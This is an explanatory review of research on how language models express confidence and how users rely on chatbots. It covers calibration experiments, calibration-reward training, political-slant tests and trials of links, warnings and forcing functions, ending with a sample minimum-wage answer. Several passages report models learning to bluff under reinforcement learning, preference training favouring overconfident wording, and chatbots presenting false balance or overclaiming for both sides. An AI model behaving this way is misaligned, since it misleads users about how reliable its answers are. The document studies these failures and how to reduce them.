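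The researchers also told the models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose a stated number of points, and declining would score zero. With a penalty of 10 points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 10/11, or 91%. The models almost never declined, even when the penalty was 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the 91% threshold, and its equivalents for other penalties, to each model's stated confidence. This improved every model's results on the exam, so the stated confidence contained information that the models weren't using. But no model's average rose above zero, the score for declining every question.

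A model's stated confidence may be a better guide to whether it will commit to an answer than to whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models in two stages. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told about the second stage. Later it saw its own answer again and had to choose between giving it to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know".

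Stated confidence predicted whether the model would stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For correctness, AUROC ranged from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.77. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the probabilities of the answer tokens separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. But in the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

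A simple decision rule could explain the 0.16 gap. If a model declines whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. To rule this out, Kumaran removed from stated confidence everything that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). This is fairly strong evidence for models that don't reason first, but weaker for reasoning models, because the probability of a final token reflects little of a long chain of reasoning.

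Kumaran's result is compatible with the penalty experiment, where the models' decisions didn't follow their confidence. Kumaran kept the stakes constant and looked at which answers a model would stand by, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues changed the stakes and found that the models didn't become more selective. A user who reads "90% sure" therefore learns something about how ready the model is to give that answer, less about whether it is right, and nothing about whether the model has taken the consequences of a mistake into account.

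### Do the words match the model's internal confidence?

Most users see words rather than percentages, so researchers also test faithful expression, which is how well the confidence conveyed by a model's wording matches its internal confidence. A common measure of internal confidence is consistency. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, take a sentence from one reply, and count how many of the other replies contradict it. If none do, the model's internal confidence in that sentence is scored as 100%.

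Even if a model uses "perhaps" differently from people, a regular user could learn what it means by the word, as long as the model uses it consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for this consistency. For each model and set of questions, they averaged the model's internal confidence in all the sentences that contained a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase again.

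Within one set of questions, the predictions for GPT-5 were off by 11 percentage points on average. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages from one set to another, the error rose to 26 points. Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Users of those two models can therefore learn something from the presence of a hedge but little from its wording.

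Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, which might make them better at expressing doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven models in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Another model rated how decisive each step of the reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between that rating and the tested model's internal confidence. The table shows two small models before and after training on examples of long reasoning. For these models, the researchers estimated internal confidence from internal activity and token probabilities as each model answered graduate-level science questions.

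| Model | How decisive it sounds | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| The same, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

During training, both models picked up a cautious style, writing more phrases of hesitation and self-correction, but their internal confidence rose slightly. Prompts that make ordinary models more faithful had almost no effect on the reasoning models in the study.

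These scores describe the chain of thought, which users may never read. The final answers could score better or worse. The scores also depend on how researchers measure internal confidence. Gani and colleagues used three methods, based on internal activity, token probabilities and consistency, which often gave conflicting results for the same text. A model may not have one true level of confidence for its words to match.

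### Why training can favour confident wording

Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes it more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. If only right answers earn points, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so the model learns to bluff, like the experts in Backus and Little's theory.

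Training on human preferences can also discourage hedging. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. Raters who know the subject may reward a justified hedge, but those who can't check an answer have to go by how it reads, and people often think less of an advisor who says "I'm not sure". If these raters choose the less hedged of two equally accurate answers slightly more often, the second model learns to score unhedged answers higher, even when they are wrong. *Relying on the Unreliable*, the source of the trivia task on hedges, also examined preference data and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty.

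The effect varies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that when models trained on human feedback stated their confidence, it was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Training may make a model's prose more assertive while the confidence percentage it gives when asked remains useful.

### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to put the Brier score into the reward. In a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program marks the answer right (z = 1) or wrong (z = 0), and the reward is

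z − (c − z)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores -0.81. With 50% confidence, a right answer scores 0.75 and a wrong one scores -0.25. A model that is right 70% of the time scores higher on average if it states 70% confidence (0.49) than if it states 90% (0.45).

When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. They attribute this to the model stating confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its answers before training, since reinforcement learning can reward only outputs that the model produces. The model learned to shift between a few high confidence values until its average confidence matched its average accuracy. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower.

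To fix this, the researchers first teach the model to use a wider range of confidence scores. They sample 50 answers to each training question and mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target confidence for an answer is halfway between its mark and the success rate for the question. If 30 of the 50 are right, each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target. It learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't copy mistakes. This first step improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement methods the researchers tried.

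Another approach rewards the model for declining. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, rank a right answer above "I don't know" and "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Simply giving "I don't know" an intermediate reward often failed, because some models came to decline everything and had no successes left to learn from. Their modified objective keeps pushing the model to succeed. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. Wrong answers could fall this much with so few right answers lost because the model had been guessing at most of the problems.

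### Matching words to confidence

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train models to report their internal confidence faithfully. "Metacognitive" here refers to a model's judgment of its own performance. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, with a confidence score after each sentence.
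2. The researchers estimate its internal confidence in each sentence from how consistent the answers are.
3. They calculate the share of sentences whose stated score is close to that estimate.
4. The model predicts what this share will be.
5. Answers with above-average faithfulness receive a stronger push, and the push is strongest when the model's prediction was accurate.
6. After training, a separate model turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader and rewrites the answer so that it reads naturally.

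Suppose 80% of the sentences in an answer are faithful. If the model predicted 90%, the squared error is 0.01 and the method multiplies the training signal by 1.99. If it predicted 20%, the squared error is 0.36 and the multiplier is 1.64. Liu and colleagues report results up to 63% better than standard reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy. In human evaluations, people preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time.

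*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that corrects a model's wording after it has answered. A group of language models first reads the answer and estimates how confident it sounds. Readers interpret wording differently, so the system keeps a spread of estimates. It then adjusts the middle of that spread using earlier answers that have been marked right or wrong. If answers that sound 90% certain have been right 65% of the time, the middle drops to about 65%. Finally, the system looks up hedges that convey the adjusted level of confidence to readers, and an editing model works them into the answer.

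The correction improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit it. It also brought an improvement of up to 66% in what Yeh and colleagues call faithfulness, meaning how little a reader's belief has to change on learning the truth. The readers who supplied the estimates were language models, so people may interpret the hedges differently. The correction keeps answers in essentially the same order from most to least certain, so it can stop a model from sounding too sure overall, but it can't make the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

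### The missing answer key

Nearly all of these tests and training methods need somebody to mark the answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they used only questions with verifiable answers, and the reward in RLCR can't be calculated without a mark. Measuring consistency is the exception, because it requires only more answers from the same model. But a model that puts job losses from a higher minimum wage at 2% in all ten of its replies counts as fully confident, even if it learned the figure from one side's studies. Wording that faithfully conveyed that confidence would then mislead the user.

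Researchers can eventually check a model's contested forecasts, such as those about elections, inflation or employment, against what happened, provided the events occur after its training data ends and it can't look up the results. They need many forecasts to do this well. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 independent forecasts at 70% confidence, between 61 and 79 will usually come true, so a sample of that size would not reveal a modest bias. Fifty forecasts about one election night provide far less evidence than fifty independent forecasts, because a single polling error can make them all wrong. Developers also replace models within months, often before a two-year forecast has come due. Resolved forecasts are still the best evidence available on any contested question, though a good record on elections is only weak evidence that a model can forecast the effects of a policy.

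For disputed facts, the nearest substitute for an answer key is a meta-analysis. A researcher could ask a chatbot for a range that should contain 80% of published estimates, then count how many it contains. This tests whether the chatbot reports the literature accurately, but the literature itself may be biased. The range also has to match the question. Suppose 88 independent studies have estimates that typically differ from their average by 4 percentage points. The random error in the average is then only about 0.4 points, so a range that is right for the next study's estimate would be far too wide for the average effect. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that the studies share, such as those caused by a tendency to publish striking results.

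A stricter test would ask a chatbot to predict the results of studies on disputed questions that are not yet published, but its score would still depend on which study it was graded against. A forecast of the employment effect of California's $20 fast-food wage would have scored well or badly depending on whether the examiner used the study that estimated a 3.5% loss or the one that found no fall.

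The spread of expert opinion can show when a model is too sure. In 2013 the University of Chicago asked a panel of leading economists whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed and about a third disagreed. A chatbot that claimed 95% confidence either way would have needed to justify it. But the share of experts who agree is not the probability that they are right. Suppose nine of ten experts say yes, and each is right 60% of the time on such questions. If they judged independently, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the answer is yes is 96%. If they all relied on the same flawed study, it could be close to 60%. People with different politics may also disagree about who belongs on the panel.

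Questions of value have no outcome against which to score a chatbot's confidence, and no substitute measure works. Researchers can still check whether a chatbot correctly reports how many people hold each view, whether those people accept its description of their reasons, and whether it treats similar cases alike. These checks test how accurately and fairly the chatbot describes a debate, but they don't show how sure anyone should be about the conclusion.

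### Testing for political slant

Nobody can grade the value judgments as right or wrong, so companies test whether a chatbot treats the two sides alike. Older studies gave models political questionnaires, but *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that the answers changed depending on how a question was worded and whether the test forced the model to choose. More recent tests examine ordinary replies.

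In October 2025 OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, from a charged liberal wording to a charged conservative one. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for five faults: stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side only, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that charged liberal prompts made replies more biased than charged conservative ones did. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, though most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

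Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are for the same task from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a Claude model judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%. The differences among the first four are too small to mean much.

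Both companies wrote their own tests and used their own models as graders. Anthropic repeated the grading with other models, including one of OpenAI's, and got broadly similar results. That makes simple favouritism less likely, but graders trained on similar text could make the same mistakes about what counts as neutral.

For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge replies from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans saw most models as leaning left. Replies seemed less slanted when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral. Such perceptions matter even when they are mistaken, because they affect how far people let a chatbot persuade them. But they can't show that an answer was wrong. If the evidence on a factual question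 favours one party's position, an accurate answer will seem slanted to many readers.

### Even-handed and still miscalibrated

A chatbot can pass these tests and still be badly calibrated, for example through false balance. Suppose it presents a set of factual disputes as 50–50 when the evidence justifies 95% confidence in one side of each. Its expected Brier score would be 0.25, whereas stating 95% would give about 0.05.

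Overclaiming equally for both sides has the same effect. A chatbot asked to argue for a higher minimum wage might write that studies have shown no job losses. If asked to argue against it, the chatbot might write that studies have proved large losses. If the two essays were equally fluent and thorough, a test that compares paired essays could rate the chatbot as even-handed, though both essays misstate the evidence.

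Good calibration doesn't rule out slant either. Suppose a chatbot is 80% sure of each of 100 factual claims, half of which suit the left and half the right, and 80 turn out to be true. Its ECE is zero. But if 35 of the 50 claims that suit the left are true, and 45 of the 50 that suit the right, the chatbot is 10 points overconfident on the first group and 10 points underconfident on the second. Testers can find this slant only by scoring each side's claims separately, which requires claims that can be marked true or false.

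## Ways to reduce overreliance, and what an answer on a political question should contain

Even a well-calibrated chatbot is sometimes wrong, so researchers have also tried to help users catch bad answers by adding links, explanations, delays, questions and warnings. Getting users to reject more wrong answers while still accepting right ones is harder than reducing overreliance by making them distrust everything a chatbot says. Researchers can test whether users have become more selective only if a trial includes both right and wrong answers.

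### Sources, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues, who ran the experiment on first-person hedges, studied explanations and links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They asked 308 Americans eight yes-or-no trivia questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (about 48% does). An invented assistant called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they never learned which answers were right.

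The last two columns show how often participants would reach the right answer if the assistant were right 50% or 90% of the time and they responded to it the same way.

| Added to the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Final answer right (assistant 50% right) | Final answer right (assistant 90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
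| Links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them less likely to accept wrong answers and, if anything, more likely to accept right ones. Without either, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

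The best format depends on how accurate the assistant is. Links alone work best when the assistant is wrong half the time, but explanations become more valuable as it improves, because there are fewer wrong answers for them to make convincing. People might accept more answers of every kind from an assistant they knew to be 90% accurate, so the last column is only a rough guide.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually accepted the wrong answer. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so invented or irrelevant ones would probably help less.

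Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so something else about those questions may explain the difference. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent answers from Theta lowered people's confidence but had no reliable effect on their accuracy.

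Explanations may help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five earlier experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. Most readers can't check a general argument about labour markets that easily, but a specific figure with a link to the review it came from could be easy enough to check.

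An explanation that is hard to check may make people more confident but no more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on language models standing in for human readers. The explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the mere presence of text accounted for the rise. Because the readers were models, this is weak evidence about human users.

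### Making people think first

Another approach is to use what researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of these. Participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They looked at a photograph of a meal, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and the analysis covered 199 people.

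When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion with an ordinary explanation chose the same one 64% of the time. Forcing functions cut this to 48% and raised the share of right answers from 8% to 27%. However, people working without AI got 49% of these cases right.

Across all cases, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing functions and 56% without. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing functions lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. People rejected more bad advice but seem to have made less use of good advice, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

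An AI system's mistake also misled people more when they saw its assessment before making their own judgment, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). In a simulated court task, participants read witness testimony and judged how likely defendants were to be guilty. The AI system assessed the first two cases correctly and the third one wrongly.

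Later tests of forcing functions have been less encouraging. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine a step failing, and some did both. None of these exercises significantly changed overreliance compared with no prompt. But people who looked for assumptions overrelied less than those who imagined a failure, so the kind of question may matter. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

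Friction has drawbacks even when it reduces overreliance. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people six deliberately awkward chatbots for short writing tasks. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, and another showed its reply only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and the time spent on tasks, though people also felt more ownership of what they had written. The researchers did not measure whether people caught more errors.

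Asking for the user's view first could backfire on a political question. The user usually has a view already, so asking may prompt little independent thought and may strengthen their commitment to that view. Their reply also reveals which answer would please them, but a developer could hide it from the chatbot until the chatbot has answered.

### Clarifying questions

Some chatbots now ask about the user's needs before giving advice. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the chatbot's recommendation. Each person saw one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

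| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for sound and flawed recommendations, so people became no better at telling them apart. Some of the rise was reasonable, because people who answered the questions got recommendations that matched their preferences. The others got a random choice between the options, so they had more reason to ask for changes.

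Among people who had answered the chatbot's questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when its mistake was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. The recommendation respected their preferences in both cases, so its fit with those preferences can't explain the difference. People seem to have assumed that the chatbot had got a matter right because it had asked about it.

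A chatbot that asked what a user valued before discussing the minimum wage might give a more relevant answer, but the user might check its figures less. Giving the factual estimate first and asking about values afterwards would be safer, and would also stop the user's replies from influencing the estimate.

### Disclaimers and track records

A general disclaimer is the easiest measure to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two other measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered hard logic questions from the American law school entrance exam, saw advice from GPT-4o, half of which was wrong, and answered again for a possible bonus. One group saw the advice unchanged, a second saw it with a note that began "Remember to verify this information", a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning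 without the final answer.

| Form of advice | Followed advice that would have helped | Followed advice that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad reliance. The other two measures clearly reduced reliance on bad advice, but people also tended to follow less of the good advice.

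The result for the disclaimer is fragile, because neither of the two changes it produced was clearly significant by itself. The disclaimer also brought no significant improvement in a second task, estimating how many beans were in a jar. In that task, leaving out the final figure reduced the share of people who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see under every answer.

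The wording of a warning can change its effect even when the information is the same. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, helped by an AI whose mistakes all went in the same direction. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was right 80% of the time. Those who read the error rate followed fewer wrong suggestions and repeated the AI's bias less when they later worked alone.

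In a later experiment, people who used the AI after receiving a general warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI. The samples were easy to judge by eye, so people lost little by rejecting the AI's help. On a question that users can't answer alone, the same warning could make them reject good advice too.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when researchers presented it as having values. This is an improvement only if people had been giving the AI's advice more weight than it deserved.

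A user most needs to know how accurate a chatbot is on the topic at hand, and an overall error rate leaves this out. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time about election rules and 65% of the time about disputed policy effects, for an average of 80%. If it rejects a claim that a user is 60% sure of, the user's confidence should drop to 7% on the first topic and to 45% on the second. A user who knows only the average would drop to 27% on both.

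None of these trials showed people a model's track record by topic. Support for doing so comes from other findings, such as Zhang's students misjudging which subjects a model was good at. The Milan experiments suggest that the benefit could be limited, because participants still gave an advisor's advice too little weight after reading how accurate they and the advisor were. On political topics, a developer could publish accuracy scores for resolved forecasts and summaries of published studies, but not for value judgments.

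### What developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published rules for how their models should handle confidence, opinions and balance.

Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly, explain how much support each has, and give each space in proportion to that support. It should not pursue its own agenda. If a user states a position, the model can acknowledge it, but the facts in its answer should stay the same.

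The Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its default is for models to express doubt in everyday language and give percentages or confidence intervals only when users ask for them. That default fits poorly with evidence that people interpret words such as "possible" very differently. A model can still report a range of published estimates without being asked, because the range describes the research rather than the model's own confidence.

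Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to express confidence that matches the evidence, even where this conflicts with an official body's position. On contested political questions, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its own opinions, and it may decline to share them when asked. This reticence is for questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the constitution treats deliberately vague answers as a failure of honesty.

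Both companies therefore reject false balance as well as partisanship. Neither prescribes a format for a policy estimate. Published rules also don't guarantee how a chatbot will behave, as NPR found when it asked for voting recommendations.

### A sample answer on the minimum wage

Suppose the user who expects a 10% loss of teenage employment asks whether the minimum wage should rise by a third. A chatbot could reply:

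> The best single estimate is that about 2% fewer teenagers would be in work than without the rise. Prominent studies imply anything from no loss to about 10%, so your figure is at the high end. That range shows how far studies differ and is not a margin of error around the 2%, which comes from a 2024 review of 88 studies [link] and assumes that teenagers' average pay would rise by 15%. Economists disagree because nobody can observe what would have happened without a rise, and they estimate it in different ways. Neumark and Wascher found losses when they compared states over time [link]. Card and Krueger found none when they compared fast-food restaurants in two neighbouring states [link]. Studies of one large rise, California's $20 fast-food wage, disagree so far. If they came to agree on large losses, 2% would look too low. Whether the wage should rise also depends on how you weigh higher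 pay for many workers against lost jobs for some, which research can't settle for you.

The 2% follows from Dube and Zipperer's finding that job losses in the typical published study cancel about 13% of the potential gain in earnings. If average pay rises by 15%, employment falls by about 0.13 × 15 = 2%. The 15% is an assumption, set below the full third because some teenagers already earn more than the minimum. If average pay rose by the full third, the loss would be about 4%. A real answer would need a source for the pay rise, and it might need a different figure for teenagers because the review also covers other workers.

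The table links each part of the answer to a finding and marks what is still inference, because none of the experiments described so far tested it on a political topic.

| Part of the answer | Finding behind it | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate and a range | Ranges cost less trust than vague statements of doubt, including for migration figures | That people with strong views will use the whole range instead of choosing the end they prefer |
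| The basis, with links | Links helped people reject wrong answers to trivia questions | That people will open links they expect to disagree with |
| Who disagrees and why | Hearing that experts disagree slightly lowers credibility | That giving the reason for the disagreement limits the loss |
| What would change the estimate | An official who admitted uncertainty about a vaccine lost less trust when the figure changed | That this works for a chatbot, whose users seldom see a correction |
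| Values kept apart from facts | A bare recommendation was enough to shift people's answers to an everyday moral dilemma | That separating the two helps users apply their own values |
| The same confidence for every user | People prefer caveats on evidence they dislike, and trust models that agree with them | That identical answers help users on both sides judge better |

The account of who disagrees is there for accuracy, since it may slightly reduce trust.

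A user who began by claiming that minimum wages never cost jobs should get the same estimate, range and links. Only the remark about the user's own figure should change, to explain that "no loss" is at the low end of the studies' estimates.

### Objections to the sample answer

Careful answers tend to be long, and the persuasion trials found that chatbots persuade more when they make more factual claims. The sample answer limits this risk by making only about seven checkable claims, compared with 22 per conversation in the most persuasive settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated. Its claims also point in both directions, and the user can ask for more. But it contains an explanation, and explanations made Theta's wrong answers more convincing. Researchers could measure this danger by giving people versions with correct and incorrect estimates and comparing how much each changes their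 views.

A chatbot that refuses to take sides may hide settled facts. The sample answer takes a position on the facts and leaves open only what the user should value. Its wide range reflects the state of minimum wage research, and a chatbot should not express the same uncertainty about a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. People can also dispute the line between facts and values, for example when they disagree about whether to judge a policy by jobs, hours or total earnings. A chatbot can deal with this by stating which outcome its estimate measures.

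Many users will want a verdict, and the first sentence of the answer gives them one on the factual question. If they press for a recommendation, the chatbot can make it conditional. Someone who cares most about the total earnings of low-paid workers has a reason to favour the rise, since in the typical study the gains far exceed the losses, while someone who cares most about teenagers finding a first job has a reason to prefer a smaller rise. Some users may switch to a chatbot that tells them what to think. A developer would have to accept that loss, because a more decisive answer would present a value judgment as if the evidence had settled it.

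People can also rely on a confidence figure instead of checking the answer, a risk that Warren's interviews and Villavicencio's diagram of scores both highlighted. The sample answer therefore has no overall confidence score, and it explains what its range measures.

Links carry a similar risk. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, even though people opened the links only about a quarter of the time. Placing each link beside the claim it supports would at least make checking quicker. To find out whether links help, developers should count how many wrong answers users catch, since users may trust an answer more just because it has links.
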